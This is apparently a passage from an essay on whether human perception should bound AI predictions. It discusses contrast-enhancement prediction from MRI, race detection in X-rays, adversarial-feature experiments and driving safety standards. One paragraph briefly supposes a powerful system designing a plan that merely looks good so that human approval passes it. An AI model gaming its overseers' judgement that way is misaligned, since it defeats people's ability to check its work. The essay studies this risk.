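Doctors often inject a contrast agent containing gadolinium before scanning a brain tumour. Some tumours take up the agent and show brightly, which affects decisions about treatment, but patients with allergies or kidney trouble may not be able to have the injection. In *Predicting brain tumour enhancement from non-contrast MRI with artificial intelligence*, Ruffle, Mohinta and colleagues (2026) trained a model to predict from scans taken without the agent whether any tumour would show brightly with it. The correct answers came from scans of the same patients taken with the agent.

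Eleven experienced radiologists tried the same task on 100 scans each, with no time limit. The model's balanced accuracy, which averages its scores on scans with a tumour that lights up and scans without one, was 83.0% on 1,109 scans. The radiologists' majority verdict reached 71.7% on 564 of those scans. Both sets included all 117 scans without such a tumour, so the results on those can be compared directly. The reported rates imply that the model got 87 of them right and the radiologists 77. The radiologists made 1,100 readings of the 564 scans, just under two per scan, so the "majority" was often one person.

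Radiologists don't normally do this task, because they can look at the scan with contrast. Some of the gap may come from lack of practice, as with ImageNet's dog breeds. The indistinguishability version allows the model to treat two scans differently if radiologists can see a difference between them, even if they don't know what it means. If they can't see any difference, that version requires the same prediction for both scans, even if only one of the tumours will light up with contrast. A model that obeyed it could never use information invisible to radiologists, which is a large part of the reason for having the model.

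Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues (2022), in *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*, trained networks to predict patients' self-reported race from medical images, which radiologists widely believe to be almost impossible. On chest X-rays from hospitals not used in training, the networks had an AUC of 0.91 to 0.99. The AUC is the chance that a network gives a higher score to a random patient from a group than to a random patient from outside it, so guessing gives 0.5. Body-mass index alone gave only 0.55 and recorded diseases only 0.61, and the researchers never found out which features the networks used. Networks trained on X-rays filtered to leave only the finest detail still did well when radiologists couldn't tell that the images were X-rays.

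Yang, Liu and colleagues later asked three radiologists to judge patients' race from 480 chest X-rays (*Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging*, 2025). The radiologists did only slightly better than guessing. A general chest X-ray model, with a simple classifier applied to its internal outputs, scored 0.78 at identifying Black patients.

The usual way of measuring human tolerance doesn't work for tasks that people can barely do. Hu and colleagues set the limit for a change at the point where people's performance starts to drop. Radiologists who are almost guessing from a clear X-ray can hardly do worse with a blank one, so by this method they tolerate every possible change, and a model would have to keep its accuracy even on the blank image.

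Someone has to decide which true facts a system should use, because neither ground truth nor human perception settles that. The network is right about the patient's race, but a hospital that wants to find lung disease has no use for that information. Yang and colleagues found that their model missed disease more often in women, younger patients and Black patients, and that the differences between groups were larger than for radiologists. They think the demographic information in the model may explain this, though they haven't shown that it does. A rule against using anything people can't perceive would prevent the model from reading race, but it would also rule out predicting how a tumour will respond to contrast.

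### Patterns that predict the label

Ordinary photographs also contain information that people miss. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) argues that networks are vulnerable to adversarial examples because they learn to use this information.

They define a feature as any number f(x) that one can compute from a picture, scaled to have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Suppose there are two classes, with y = 1 for dogs and y = −1 for cats. A feature is useful if

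average of y × f(x) ≥ ρ, for some ρ above 0,

and it is robustly useful if, for some γ above 0,

average of [ minimum over permitted changes d of y × f(x + d) ] ≥ γ.

A feature that measures head shape might average 0.6, and the permitted changes might lower it by at most 0.1, so it would still average at least 0.5 under attack. A feature that measures a faint texture might average 0.4 but drop by 1 under attack, to −0.6, and so indicate the wrong animal. Ordinary training rewards a network for using both features because it rewards only correct prediction.

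To show that such fragile features exist in real data, Ilyas and colleagues built a training set that looks wrong to people:

1. Take a training picture, such as a cat, and pick a target class, such as dog.
2. Make a tiny change that causes an ordinary network to answer "dog".
3. Store the picture with the label "dog", although a person still sees a cat.
4. Train a new network only on pictures like this, and test it on untouched photographs with their proper labels.

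| Labels in the training set | Accuracy on CIFAR-10 | Accuracy on a reduced ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| The original ones | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| A random target for each picture | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| The same target for every picture of a class | 43.7% | 64.4% |

The bottom row is the most convincing. If every cat in the training set is labelled "dog", a network that learnt from visible shapes would call the cats in the test set "dogs" and get almost everything wrong. The network got 43.7% on CIFAR-10, where guessing would give 10%. It must therefore have learnt from the tiny changes, and what it learnt also holds in ordinary photographs.

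Fragile features don't explain every adversarial example. Ilyas and colleagues note that Nakkiran constructed some that don't use these features. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) calls such cases "adversarial bugs", meaning blind spots specific to one trained network.

### Failure of alignment or ordinary learning

The experiment could mean that the network learned something that merely accompanies dogs instead of what people mean by "dog", or that it did exactly what it was trained to do. Ilyas and colleagues point out that a tail is no more natural to a classifier than any other feature that predicts equally well. They accept that people may want something else from a classifier, but conclude that engineers must then build human priors into its training explicitly.

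*Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020) asks whether people would use features they currently miss to define their own categories if they could recognise them. Radiologists surely would if they could learn to see which tumours will light up, but few people would redefine "dog" to include a cat with the right texture.

The better test seems to be why a pattern goes with the label. A pattern caused by the tumour should still be there at another hospital. A pattern caused by the scanner that one hospital happens to use for its sickest patients won't be. Visibility to people is only a rough guide to this, and it isn't the same as robustness either. Gichoya and colleagues' networks still scored 0.74 to 0.80 on noisy X-rays and 0.64 to 0.72 on blurred ones, although they were using something that radiologists can't identify. (That is robustness to corruptions. An attacker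 might still erase the signal easily.)

The definitions of robustness leave people to choose which changes to permit. If they permit every change that humans can't notice, an attacker can freely alter any feature that is wholly invisible to humans, so no such feature can count as robust. Robustness in this sense then conflicts directly with accuracy beyond what human perception allows.

Some of those who see a failure of alignment argue that matching human vision is a small version of the AI alignment problem, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue what people want. People can recognise a tortoise but can't write down the rule they use, so engineers convey the rule through labelled examples. The resulting network agrees with people on nearly all ordinary pictures, even noisy ones, but a search program can easily find pictures on which it doesn't. Nobody can write down human values either.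 On this argument, engineers who can't get a network to match human vision, for which there are well-established tests, shouldn't expect to solve the larger problem.

Human judgement may also fail on inputs that a program has optimised. Gaziv and colleagues altered photographs of animals in ways that changed most people's answers, and a perfect copy of human vision would make the same mistakes. A perfect copy of human approval might similarly approve of a plan that a powerful system had designed to look good. This problem is more serious for alignment than for vision, because one can check an answer about an animal against the original photograph, while there may be nothing to check a judgement about values against except what people would say given more time and information. The human function still has some value as a target, since ordinary networks fail on tiny changes that people withstand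 easily.

### The careful and competent driver

Regulators of automated driving already use human drivers as a standard. Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires the government to write safety principles that aim to make self-driving vehicles at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers, and to make roads safer than they would be without such vehicles. In 2025 the government said it planned to bring the whole Act into force in the second half of 2027.

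UN Regulation 157, which covers cars that keep themselves in their lane, applies a similar standard to particular situations, such as another car cutting in. Its guidance simulates a competent and careful driver who takes 0.4 seconds to perceive a risk and another 0.75 seconds to start braking. A collision counts as preventable if that driver would avoid it. According to the guidance, automated systems may also avoid some collisions that the simulated driver can't.

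Both rules set a minimum, and the British one adds a target for the roads as a whole. Neither requires a car to see as people do or to copy their mistakes. Both also use a good driver as the standard instead of an average one, who may be tired or looking at a phone. But a careful driver might well follow the repainted sign, and a car that only has to match that driver may follow it too.

### Human tolerance as a minimum

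One compromise is to treat human tolerance as a minimum and use ground truth to judge performance beyond it. This works only with the correctness version. The other three versions can require a wrong answer, as the Czech recordings and the tumour scans show, and a system that gave the right answer would then fail to meet the minimum.

The minimum can apply to each input or to the average. The fitted Czech recogniser beat three of the four assistants, but it almost certainly missed words that one of them caught. A minimum for every recording would reject it, and the teenager would lose a device they find useful. A minimum for the average would accept it, but can also let through a system that makes a kind of mistake no person would make, which is a worse problem for a car than for a transcript. The British rule compares overall levels of safety, while the UN guidance compares safety in each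 situation. For anything that can kill people, the UN approach seems safer, provided that someone also checks the average.

Going beyond the minimum requires a source of truth. The tumour study had the second scan, and the 25 Czech recordings came from a script. For another test, in which the teenager answered questions freely, Nadrchal and colleagues had to rely on an expert listener. The "ground truth" is then the report of the best available person, and a recogniser that outperformed that person would be penalised for it. Asking the speaker to confirm each transcript would be slower but would avoid the problem. There may be no truth about the main object in a holiday photograph beyond what people say, in which case the second half of the compromise adds nothing.

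The truth also doesn't determine which changes a system must withstand. Without human perception as the standard, that list has to be based on how the system will be used. For the teenager's recogniser, it would include a boiling kettle, a television and a new phone, and the test would compare accuracy with and without each. For the tumour model, it would include other scanners and patients who move. But a list made in advance will leave something out, which is the weakness the human-tolerance definition was meant to avoid.
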